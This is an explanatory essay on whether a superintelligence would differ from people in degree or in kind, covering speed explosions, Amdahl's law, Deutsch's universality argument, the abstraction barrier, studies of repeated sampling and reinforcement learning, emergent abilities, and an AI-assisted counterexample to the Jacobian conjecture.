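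AI agents are typically "several times faster" than skilled people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, though this depends on the model, the task and the set-up. METR's time horizon measures how long a task takes a human expert, so a model that can do a 16-hour task may finish it in far less than 16 hours. On very large jobs, the lead over one person can be greater. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI project that translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language into another in under two weeks. A programmer who translated 500 lines every working day would need about four years. But a lead that large can come from many agents working in parallel, so it is weak evidence about the speed of any one of them.

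The effort settings also show how much a model gains from more thinking. GPT-6 Astra scores 43 when it spends 3.1 minutes on a task, 52 at 6.6 minutes, 55 at 8.0 minutes and 57 at 19.2 minutes. If faster chips let it do 19 minutes' work in three, it could score 57 in about the time it now takes to score 43. Speed can therefore improve the answers a system gives by a deadline. But the gains shrink quickly, from nine points for the first extra three and a half minutes to two points for the last eleven.

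### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

People often run Good's intelligence explosion together with a speed explosion, in which each machine designs a faster one. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates the two. The argument for a speed explosion goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, and Chalmers quotes Yudkowsky's short version of it. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once human-level AI systems do the designing, the first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

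2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

and by the end of the fourth year speed would have passed every finite limit. Chalmers accepts that physics rules this out, but he thinks it unlikely that human processing is anywhere near the physical limits.

On this schedule, the twentieth doubling would come about two minutes before the end of the fourth year. The machines would then be running a million times faster than at the start, though nothing in the argument makes them more intelligent. Chalmers also considers a combined case in which every generation is 10% more intelligent as well as twice as fast. After twenty generations, those machines would be 6.7 times as intelligent as the first ones, if intelligence can be measured on a scale where such a ratio is meaningful. He regards the speed and intelligence explosions as logically independent. He also assumes that an increase in speed alone is not an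 increase in intelligence, but this is a choice of terms, so it cannot settle whether a much faster mind would differ from us in kind.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers, Marcus Hutter (2012), who helped devise the Legg–Hutter score, considers who would notice such an explosion. He imagines a simulated world whose inhabitants have human-like minds. If the computer speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants notice nothing, because each thought takes as many of their own seconds as before. If they have a window onto the real world, they see it slow down, and the people in it appear slower "but not dumber". Those people see the inhabitants speed up until they are too fast to follow. Hutter concludes that a speed explosion is not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

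Hutter then considers using the extra computing power to add inhabitants. Each would remain as intelligent as before. The larger society might invent things faster and become more intelligent as a whole, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. But he sees no clear link between the number of individuals who take part in a decision and the intelligence of the result.

Hutter's argument about even acceleration is right, but it concerns what the inhabitants can perceive. An outside observer could still see them finish a century of work in an hour. The case that matters for superintelligence is therefore a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not. Hutter compares this to slowing down the environment. The mind receives less information per thought, but it can consider each observation for longer. He expects this to improve its decisions, up to a limit set by the scarcity of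 information.

A fast enough program could play perfect chess without any insight into the game, by following every possible line of play to the end, but no computer is fast enough to do this. Many programs give better answers the longer they run, though Hutter writes that on realistic learning problems they usually stop improving before they reach the best possible answer. He concludes that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Running a crude procedure faster may make it look brilliant, but only if its answers keep improving with more time.

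### Waiting for the outside world

Solomonoff's series counts the time designers spend thinking but not the time a factory needs to make the new processors. If manufacturing took three months per generation, speed could double at most four times a year, however fast the designers thought. It would rise up to sixteenfold a year, but it would not become infinite in the fourth year or any later one.

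The computer engineer Gene Amdahl gave his name to the general rule, which he put forward in 1967 for computers with several processors. It applies equally to a mind that has to wait for deliveries, replies or machines. Suppose that waiting makes up a fraction *w* of the time a project takes and thinking makes up the rest. If thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*)

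times faster. With a tenth of the time spent waiting, thinking ten times faster makes the project 5.3 times faster, and thinking a thousand times faster makes it 9.9 times faster. Even unlimited speed of thought cannot take it past ten. A ten-year project of this sort contains nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. A mind running a million times faster would do the thinking in less than five minutes, and the project would take a year and five minutes. If half the original time was waiting, the limit would be a factor of two.

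AI agents already face this problem on a small scale. Claude Opus 5 needed between 76 and 103 turns for the office assignments mentioned above. In each turn, an agent typically takes an action and must wait for the result before responding to it. Faster chips reduce the model's computing time but do not speed up a slow website.

Supporters of the speed argument can reply that a fast thinker need not keep to the old plan. Sandberg warns against underestimating how much people can gain by recasting a problem. Computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient method for every case of the logic problem 3-SAT, but circuit designers routinely solve the cases they need by using rules of thumb. A fast mind could look for similar ways to shorten its waiting. Suppose the year of waiting consists of twelve month-long deliveries, which the old plan ordered one after another. The mind has plenty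 of time to plan, since one day outside gives it 2,700 years. If it works out at the start everything it will need, it can order all twelve together and wait one month. The project then takes about a month instead of ten years, which is about 120 times faster.

This is harder if each order depends on how the last part fitted. If each fitting had two possible outcomes, the mind could still order parts for all of them in advance, but it would need 4,095 parts instead of 12. That would save eleven months but cost far more money. The mind could also try to calculate how the parts would fit, if it already knew enough about them. Otherwise it would have to wait to see how each part fitted, as it would with any task that needs slow experiments.

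Amdahl's law therefore limits the speedup from a particular plan, but a fast mind can often find a better plan. How much this helps depends on why the project involves waiting. A mathematical proof may involve almost no waiting, so a millionfold increase in speed could shorten the work nearly a millionfold. Other projects may have a delay that no plan can remove, and then making the mind faster soon stops helping.

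### What speed alone could change

Speed alone would not give a mind any new type of mental operation. A recording of a human mind sped up a million times would show ordinary human thinking if played slowly, although one day of it would take 2,700 years to play. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog suggests that if a mind cannot form certain ideas, thinking faster gives it no obvious way to form them. Working through a better mind's program by hand would not help much either, because the sped-up mind would need about 3,000 years to reproduce one second of the better mind's activity, compared with three billion years for an ordinary person.

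Speed could, however, produce results that people cannot get in practice. Sandberg notes that a weather forecast is useless if it takes years to calculate but valuable if it takes hours. He dates the arrival of self-driving cars in natural surroundings to 2006, when computers became fast enough to make driving decisions in time. Both are thresholds of the sort Economos described. Similarly, nobody could live long enough to solve a problem that needed 10,000 years of one person's continuous thought, and a large team could not solve it sooner if each step depended on the last. A mind running a million times faster would need less than four days. In Adler's terms this is only a superficial difference in kind, but it fits Bostrom's description of quality superintelligence. The distinction between speed and quality then depends on whether people could do the same work if they had enough time.

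A speed advantage far smaller than a millionfold could also decide who is able to compete. Sandberg reports that delays in automated share trading fell from seconds at the turn of the century to milliseconds by 2010. Human traders cannot compete at that speed, even though the programs have nothing like general human intelligence. He cites one estimate that being a single millisecond faster is worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. The programs sometimes make poor trades, as in 2013, when the price of oil jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of forty years earlier. But acting first can be profitable even when the judgement is poor. In contests where the first to act takes most of the reward, a mind no better than ours could therefore shut people out by being only somewhat faster. If both sides have to wait a year for the same delivery, however, even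 a mind a million times faster may gain little.

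## What could a more general mind do at the same speed?

A superintelligence might differ in kind from people even if it thought no faster than they do. Animals differ from people in ways that extra time would not seem to remove, and the difference between people and a superintelligence might be similar.

### A thousand years as a dog

In 1993 Vinge asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" A dog's mind running at a million times normal speed would live those thousand years in less than nine hours. Vinge evidently expected the answer to be no but did not argue for it.

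His essay contains a possible reason. Vinge writes that animals can invent things, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each variation has to be tested in the real world. People can ask "what if?" and test the answer in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Oddly, this describes the benefit of a new mental ability as a gain in speed. Natural selection might eventually reach the same result, but it needs many generations of dogs, and a single dog that lived for a thousand years would still have the brain it was born with.

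The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, gave a more specific example in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets out. A faster dog would only shake faster because, according to Deutsch, a dog has no concept of making matters worse for a while in order to get free.

People meet the same obstacle with a Rubik's Cube. Once a player has finished one side, solving the rest means breaking that side up for a few moves. A player who refuses to undo finished work will stay stuck, even at a million turns a second. Accepting temporary losses removes the obstacle without extra speed. Deutsch adds that this idea is not especially complicated, and that evolution could easily have given it to an animal that often needed it.

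Real dogs may be cleverer than this, but the example shows how a slow mind could solve a problem that a fast one can't. It bears on superintelligence only if human thinking has similar gaps.

### Talents that nobody has

Bostrom's comparisons with other animals and with people who lack a particular mental ability support the idea of such gaps. The animal comparison is hard to interpret because a chimpanzee differs from a person in many ways, including brain size, language and schooling. The comparison between people is easier to interpret. People with congenital amusia, for instance, may be unable to recognise a familiar tune without its words, even though their hearing and general intelligence are normal. Some abilities therefore seem to depend on particular brain circuits, which more thinking time does not replace.

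Some people lack talents that others have, so there may also be talents that all people lack. *Superintelligence 5* suggests a research project to list talents that humans could feasibly have but do not, and to work out what someone who had them could achieve. One candidate might be the ability to notice a mistake in a long argument as immediately as we recognize a familiar face. Someone with that talent could think at an ordinary pace and still be a far better mathematician than anyone alive.

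But people who lack an ability often find a way to manage without it. Someone who cannot recognise faces may identify friends by their voices, hair or way of walking. This takes longer and may fail when a friend gets a haircut, but it often works. Lacking a talent may therefore make a task slower and less reliable rather than impossible. If this is true of every talent humanity lacks, the apparent difference in kind between a more general mind and ours is a difference in time and effort.

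### Wider range and better solutions

A mind can be better than ours at the same speed by handling more types of task, which is generality, or by finding better solutions, which is quality. AlphaGo had quality with almost no generality. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move surprised expert commentators and proved highly effective. Genewein and colleagues quote Lee calling the move "creative and beautiful". A system that did every office job as well as an average employee would be very general but would never produce a solution that people could not. Because a system can have one of these qualities without the other, the philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, separates "savant" AI from superintelligence.

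Sometimes a system gains quality by giving up range. Designers can build in assumptions, called inductive biases, about the problems it will meet, so that it can learn from fewer examples and search fewer possibilities. Genewein and colleagues point out that such assumptions usually also limit how well the system can do on a broad set of tasks, and that extra compute does not remove this limit. For example, a program that assumes every puzzle has a symmetrical solution will find symmetrical solutions quickly but will never find any others, however long it runs.

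On hard problems, though, broader knowledge often leads to better solutions, because the best solution in one field may depend on an idea from another. The philosopher Margaret Boden calls an unfamiliar combination of familiar ideas "combinational creativity". Someone who has mastered three fields can look for connections between three pairs of fields, while a mind that had mastered a hundred could look at 4,950 pairs. Most pairs would yield nothing, and a hundred specialists would cover the same fields between them. But before the specialists can notice a connection, two of them have to meet and understand enough of each other's work, whereas a single mind would already know both fields.

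In general relativity, Einstein explained gravity using curved space, which mathematicians had studied in the nineteenth century for other reasons. A very general mind could make many more connections like this between fields at human speed. It would not need any new mental operation, and a person who happened to know both fields could have made any one of the connections.

### Could people understand anything that a superintelligence could?

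The main objection to a difference in kind begins with computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a paper tape according to fixed rules. He showed that one such machine, which computer scientists call universal, can carry out any calculation that any other can, given the right program and enough tape. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules, so people are also universal in this sense. Deutsch told the investor Naval Ravikant that if aliens arrived with better computers than ours, the computers could be faster and have more memory, "but that's it".

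Deutsch applies this to minds in two steps, starting with the brain as hardware. He told Patel that every limitation of our hardware comes down to speed and memory, and that people could extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we could use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He thinks this is also true of specialised circuits. Suppose someone is born without the part of the brain responsible for mathematical insight. That part works by exchanging electrical signals with the rest of the brain and changing the concentrations of chemicals, so an artificial device that calculated the right signals and chemical changes could give the person the missing ability. If Deutsch is right, people could also acquire a talent that no human has yet had.

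The second step concerns understanding, which Deutsch separates from calculation. He imagines a large arrangement of dominoes that performs a calculation about prime numbers. Someone could follow every domino as it strikes the next and correctly predict that a certain one will never fall, without learning that the reason has to do with primes. So besides universal computation, his conclusion requires people to be "universal explainers", able to grasp any explanation that any other being could.

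The astrophysicist Martin Rees doubts this. He wrote that a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory, and that there may likewise be aspects of reality our brains cannot grasp. Deutsch replies that if the obstacle is speed or memory, computers can help us overcome it. He compares belief in any other obstacle to belief in magic, because it puts part of the world beyond explanation. He also thinks that people who claim something is impossible should explain why, since without an explanation one could claim a limit anywhere. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, but nobody has produced a comparable proof about human understanding.

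The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, considers Rees's view the more scientific one. He writes that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes or the folding of proteins. This is a good reason to expect limits to our understanding, but it does not show where they are. Evolution did not prepare anyone for black holes, yet physicists have a successful theory of them. Horgan answers that a theory can succeed without being understood. He thinks most physicists accept quantum mechanics because its predictions work, not because it makes sense to them. Deutsch believes he does understand it, through the theory that there are many parallel universes, but Horgan notes that few other physicists find that theory convincing. Horgan and Deutsch therefore disagree about whether people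 have understood even quantum mechanics, the theory Rees used as his example.

Patel also asked how all humans can be universal explainers if the least literate adults could never explain quantum computing. In a national survey, between 21% and 24% of American adults were at the lowest level of literacy, which meant they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a deposit slip. Deutsch answered that brain damage cannot account for so many people, so the gap must lie in their "software", meaning their knowledge, culture and interests. He gave the example of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain that could learn it, but is not interested enough to study it.

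Patel then pointed to identical twins raised in different families. Their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, he said, roughly as closely as one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unmeasured trait that affects how families treat them. That is possible, but an unidentified trait could explain almost any correlation, and Deutsch himself objects to limits on understanding that could apply to anything.

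The claim that every healthy person is a universal explainer is only about what people could do in principle. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares it to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, although real ones have finite memory and run at different speeds. Deutsch accepts that people have such limits, but he expects technology to remove them.

Allowing changes to the brain weakens his conclusion, however. Deutsch also told Patel that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. If abilities gained this way count, human thought is within an ape's range too. Yet Deutsch believes that humans are creative and other animals are not, which is a clear difference in kind. He could answer that the ape would need a new program, whereas a person would need only more knowledge, speed and memory. That may be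 true, but the universality of computation doesn't show it, because a universal computer can run an ape's program, a person's or a superintelligence's.

Extra memory might also change a person more than Deutsch allows. As Towell noted, we can't think about everything in a notebook at once. If understanding an explanation required thinking about all of it at once, the extra memory would have to become part of the brain, and the person who understood the explanation would no longer have an ordinary human mind.

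### Eight ways to resolve a problem

A minor recent version of the objection holds that future AI will be "super-equipped" rather than superintelligent. On this view, computer parts are far faster than neurons, as in hardware comparisons such as Legg's, but that is a difference in equipment. Intelligence is the ability to make sense of conflicting or incomplete demands under constraints, and there are supposedly exactly eight ways to do this. A system that used all eight as well as possible would be as intelligent as possible, and more speed or memory would only help it do the same things on a larger scale.

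The number eight is open to doubt. The scheme has three types of constraint (resources, information and structure) and four types of response (reallocate, reinterpret, restructure and reorganise). That makes twelve combinations, so reaching eight requires a reason to merge or exclude some. Someone who drew the categories differently could get another number. The scheme's defence is that a ninth way is inconceivable, but this may reflect the limits of the person trying to conceive of it more than the limits of minds in general.

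A more serious problem is that a complete list would not establish a ceiling. Turing's machine has only a few basic actions. It reads a symbol, writes one, moves along the tape and changes its internal state. This list is complete, yet people can combine the actions into a program that prints zeros forever or one that plays chess better than any human. Two programs built from the same actions and running at the same speed can differ enormously in what they achieve in an hour, because that depends on which actions they take and in what order, which the list does not specify.

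The same view includes a test for claims of superior intelligence, which is that a result doesn't count as intelligent if nobody could explain it to humans, even with plenty of time, any more than a proof that no mathematician can follow counts as a better proof. But a mind could be right without being able to explain its results to people, though that ability is valuable. A computer can check a proof line by line even if no person follows the argument, as computers have done for some recent mathematics by AI. Engineers could likewise test a new battery without understanding how its designer thought of it.

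### How much work good judgement saves

Better thinking can let a mind plan further ahead at the same speed. Suppose a mind has ten options at every step and time to examine a million possible outcomes. If it considers every option, it can look six steps ahead, because 10<sup>6</sup> is a million. A second mind works at the same speed but can tell which two of the ten options deserve attention. It can look about 20 steps ahead, because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million.

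To look 20 steps ahead, the first mind would have to examine 10<sup>20</sup> outcomes, 100 trillion times as many as the second mind. If each mind examines a million outcomes per second, the second mind needs about one second and the first needs more than three million years.

The general rule is

*d* = log *N* / log *b*,

where *d* is the number of steps a mind can look ahead, *N* is the number of outcomes it can examine and *b* is the number of options it considers at each step. Extra speed increases *N*, while better judgement reduces *b*. Making the first mind a million times faster would take it from six steps to twelve, still eight short of the slower mind with good judgement. The amount of speed needed to make up for poor judgement also grows with the size of the search:

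| Outcomes examined | Steps ahead with ten options | Steps ahead with two options | Extra work needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | about 20 | 10<sup>14</sup> times |
| 1 billion | 9 | about 30 | 10<sup>21</sup> times |
| 1 trillion | 12 | about 40 | 10<sup>28</sup> times |

The example overstates the value of judgement by assuming that it takes no time and is never wrong. Suppose instead that choosing the two best options makes every outcome a thousand times slower to examine. The second mind can then examine only a thousand outcomes, but it still sees about ten steps ahead, compared with six for the first. Mistakes are more damaging. If the mind keeps the best option 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it has only a 36% chance of keeping the best plan through all 20 steps. At 99%, the chance is 82%. Many problems have several good solutions, so the mind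 may still find one after losing the best, but if it is confidently wrong, it can discard them all.

Genewein and colleagues report that real AI systems fit this pattern. Trying every possibility fails in nearly all realistic problems, including chess, even with more compute. Strong chess programs search while ignoring most possible moves. Much of the progress has come from rules of thumb, simplified models and learned estimates of how good a position is. Some problems may have no such shortcuts in the worst case, and better judgement would help much less with those.

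The practical answer to the universality objection is that a task can be within human reach in principle and still take too long to help anyone who needs the result. A person with enough paper could examine all 10<sup>20</sup> outcomes, but at one a second it would take about three trillion years.

However, good judgement often comes from earlier search. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It searched ahead to find good moves and learned to recognise them, which made its later searches more efficient. A fast mind could therefore develop good judgement sooner by practising more, so speed can sometimes improve quality. But the mind needs clear feedback, such as the result of a game, and must be able to learn the relevant lesson. Vinge's dog might be unable to do that even with a thousand years of experience.

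### The abstraction barrier

AlphaZero developed its own judgement, but people gave it the board, the pieces and the rules. Some researchers suspect that today's more general systems depend on people in a deeper way. In *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), Alexander Lerchner argued that computation needs a conscious being to give its symbols meaning. Genewein and colleagues, including Lerchner, discuss his related hypothesis about ability, which they call the "abstraction barrier".

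Language models learn mainly from human writing, so they acquire concepts that people have already worked out, such as force and causality. According to the hypothesis, they can combine these concepts very well but cannot form new basic ones from raw observations. Such a system might be superhuman only in speed and memory, and no single copy would get far beyond human level.

Genewein and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a model trained on as much text as a modern one, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that the model would work out general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

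They are probably right, but the model would also lack the observations that later scientists made, such as precise measurements of the planets and experiments with electricity. No person with the same education has worked out general relativity in one lifetime either. Human societies took a very long time to develop these concepts, as Genewein and colleagues acknowledge. The example makes it plausible that nobody could get from old texts to modern physics in one leap, but it does not show that a machine would be worse at this than a person.

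It is also unclear what counts as a new basic concept. Boden distinguishes combining familiar ideas and exploring an existing framework from "transformative" creativity, which creates a new framework. Genewein and colleagues say that AI's achievements so far, including AlphaGo's 37th move and proofs of new theorems, can mostly be placed in the first two categories. They suggest that a superintelligence may need transformative creativity. In their view, general relativity would qualify, although it joined a theory of gravity to existing geometry. Deutsch told Naval that the theory was not implicit anywhere until Einstein created it. But if a combination of old ideas can be this original, a system that only combines ideas might go far beyond what people have achieved.

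The computer scientist Neil Lawrence has suggested that machines might be bad at forming concepts because they can exchange huge amounts of data quickly. People can process far more information in their heads than they can take in or communicate, so they have to compress what they know into abstractions. Computers may never need to do this. If Lawrence is right, developers could overcome the handicap by restricting how much data a system receives or stores, which would force it to summarise.

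Lerchner's more fundamental argument starts from the fact that voltages in a computer chip vary continuously, and people decide which count as 0 and which as 1. *The Abstraction Fallacy* therefore calls symbolic computation a "mapmaker-dependent description" of physical events, and the mapmaker has to be a being with experiences. It concludes that AI can simulate consciousness but cannot have it. Bishop (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, finds the same claims in older work, including the philosopher John Searle's criticism of AI. He agrees that computation alone does not produce consciousness, but leaves open whether another kind of artificial system could be conscious. *Computation Enables Action* rejects the argument on the grounds that there is "nothing magical about biological brains", but accepts that there is no evidence yet of a conscious machine.

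This dispute about consciousness has less to do with ability than it may seem. Although a simulated storm makes nobody wet, a simulated addition still gives the correct sum. Similarly, if an unconscious system imitated a physicist well enough to write down a correct new theory, we would have the theory. It also doesn't matter much that people chose what the zeros and ones stand for. People decide how a digital camera turns light into numbers, yet a program can sort the resulting pictures into groups that nobody specified.

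Genewein and colleagues also think a system may get past the barrier if it learns from raw sensor data and from the results of its own actions. This remedy fits badly with Lerchner's philosophical argument, because such a system would still be a computer. If forming concepts requires conscious experience and computation cannot produce it, different training will not help. If different training does help, the barrier is a weakness of current methods and not a limit on machines. Deutsch's argument also supports the second possibility, because if the brain is a computer and can discover concepts, some program can too. Those who deny that a superintelligence would differ from us in kind therefore cannot easily combine Deutsch's view that people and machines could think about all the same things with Lerchner's view that machines could think about less.

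Another reply is that many copies could succeed where one could not. Genewein and colleagues note that a large, well-organised group might be far more capable than its members, even if each stayed near human level. This is convincing for work that needs more of the thinking the members can already do. But for the group to reach a new concept, either at least one member must be able to form it, or the group must form it in a way that no member could. For example, if dogs cannot have human insights, a million dogs together probably could not have them either.

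Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing some of this by asking whether an AI system with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. In 2025 he said the answer was clearly no. The testers would have to keep all later physics out of the training data and decide how much of the problem to explain. According to Deutsch, the mathematician David Hilbert wrote down Einstein's equations after hearing him lecture on the problem, but did not understand what they meant. A system that found both the problem and the theory by itself would be strong evidence against the abstraction barrier. A failure would be harder to interpret, since almost every physicist of Einstein's time also failed to find the theory.

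## What have AI systems shown so far?

No AI system in 2026 is a superintelligence by the usual definition, but researchers can compare weaker models with stronger ones. If a weaker model can match a stronger one given more tries or more time, the difference between them is one of degree. The stronger model may have a new ability if the weaker one keeps failing however many times it tries.

### Many tries by a weaker model

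A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models each problem up to 10,000 times and counted it as solved if any answer was right. Researchers call the share of problems solved within *k* tries "pass@*k*".

SWE-bench Lite tests whether AI systems can fix real bugs in published software. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of them on the first try and 56% within 250 tries. The best system of the time fixed 43% with one try each. Several tries with a weaker model could also cost less than one try with a stronger model. Five tries per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one try with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51.

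The averages hide large differences between problems. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it within *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of a set of programming-contest problems on the first try. With that same chance on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them within 10,000 tries, but it solved only 7.1%. It must therefore have had a fair chance on a few problems and almost none on the rest. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that a mixture of easy and difficult problems is enough to produce the smooth curves that Brown and colleagues found. So a smoothly rising average isn't evidence that the hardest problems will eventually be solved.

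Eight models from another family, Pythia, solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code. The problems were out of their reach in practice, which is what Bostrom means by "cannot" when he describes quality superintelligence. The models might still have succeeded with enough tries, since even a program that picked words at random would eventually write a correct solution.

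When a model makes thousands of attempts at a problem, someone still has to recognise the right answer. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 82.9% of a set of mathematics questions correctly at least once in 100 tries per question, and 98.4% in 10,000 tries. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer per question, by majority vote or with a second model that rated the answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. More tries can therefore replace better judgement when a program can check the results, as with formal proofs and much software, but they help far less with choosing a research strategy, which no program can check.

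### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a "base model". Many then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training raises the probability of the choices that led to correct answers. AlphaZero learned to play chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so language models might discover new ways of reasoning too.

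In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, giving both the same number of tries at problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures. The further-trained models did better on a single try, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them. With 128 tries on one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) solved about 9% more of the problems than its further-trained version. In another experiment, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved on the first try from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved within 256 tries fell.

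Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. Training on the written reasoning of a stronger model did extend what a model could solve.

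On this account, reinforcement learning improves a model's judgement by making it waste fewer tries on bad approaches, like considering two options instead of ten. A user could get the same results from the base model with a few hundred times as many tries and a way to check them.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that does not fit this account. The researchers wrote puzzles based on an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots, and invented a programming language for the solutions, so no model could have seen solutions in it during training. A model with four billion parameters failed all 100 test puzzles in one family, with 128 tries at each, but solved all of them after reinforcement learning. If its average chance of success before that training had been even one in 4,000, it would almost certainly have succeeded at least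 once in those 12,800 tries.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on these puzzles because the model never solved one and so never received a reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for programs that passed some of their tests, then rewarded only complete solutions. For about 450 further rounds of training, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, but then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

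Researchers trained models to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, and tested them on three kinds of new problem modelled on Boden's types of creativity. The models did well on harder versions of familiar problems and on problems that combined skills they had learned separately. They did poorly on problems that needed a different approach, such as noticing that a ball's starting position makes it repeat the same path forever.

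*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests that reinforcement learning adds to what a model can do when the model has the component skills but has not learned to combine them. In that case, the trained model kept its lead over the original even when each had 512 tries. When earlier training had already covered the combination, the lead disappeared after about 32 tries. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from similar experiments that making existing solutions more likely cannot explain every gain.

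Several studies from the second half of 2026 reached conclusions closer to those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with the models they started from, which could already reason at length. It divided the gains into finishing within the length limit, being right more reliably, and solving problems that the earlier model had failed in all eight tries. This last part added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of problems. Even that figure may overstate the gain, since a model can easily fail eight times on a problem it sometimes solves. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved and confirmed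 a real difference on just five.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices behind a small model's improvement after reinforcement learning, which had raised its score on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models ranked different tokens first. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way, or some 250 in a typical solution, raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Making it begin with the word "Alright" alone raised the score to 13.2%.

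The base model could evidently handle most of the task. But it scored only 14.7% when Zhang and colleagues used its own first choice wherever the two models differed, so the trained model had learned to make some choices that the base model would not normally make. A few good choices can change what follows, as in a search with many branches.

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes small models more reliable, while carefully staged training can combine simple skills into a skill the model did not have in practice. Nobody outside the leading companies can easily repeat the comparison on the strongest models, because those companies rarely release their base models. The largest model in Yang's study had 32 billion parameters. Much longer training on more varied tasks might add more skills.

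### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier dispute was about model size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on one set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at that size.

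*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes many of these jumps to the scoring. More than 92% of the apparent examples in a large collection of tests appeared under two measures that give no partial credit. If a sum counts only when every digit is right, a small gain in accuracy on each digit can cause a large jump in the score. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 credit for partly correct sums, its improvement looked gradual.

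Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models do no better than guessing until their error in predicting text falls below a certain point, even when the scoring gives partial credit. Genewein and colleagues write that formulas relating compute to ability have predicted results well over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down. The choice of score produced many of the early jumps, though probably not all. A sudden rise in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

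### The Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 an AI model helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra about maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. According to the conjecture, it then cannot send two distant points to the same place either.

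Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he found the counterexample with Fable 5, one of the company's models. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question.

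The determinant of the new map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends three different points to (−¼, 0, 0). Two of them are (0, 0, −¼) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). The map's third polynomial, 2*x* − 3*x*<sup>2</sup>*y* − *x*<sup>3</sup>*z*, is 0 at the first point because *x* is 0 there. At the second point it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. The other two polynomials take only slightly longer to check.

Finding the map is much harder. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao calls the map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". For a typical map of this size, about 1,300 terms of the determinant would have to cancel at once, and each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust. If every coefficient could be any whole number from −12 to 12, there would be about 10<sup>503</sup> maps to try.

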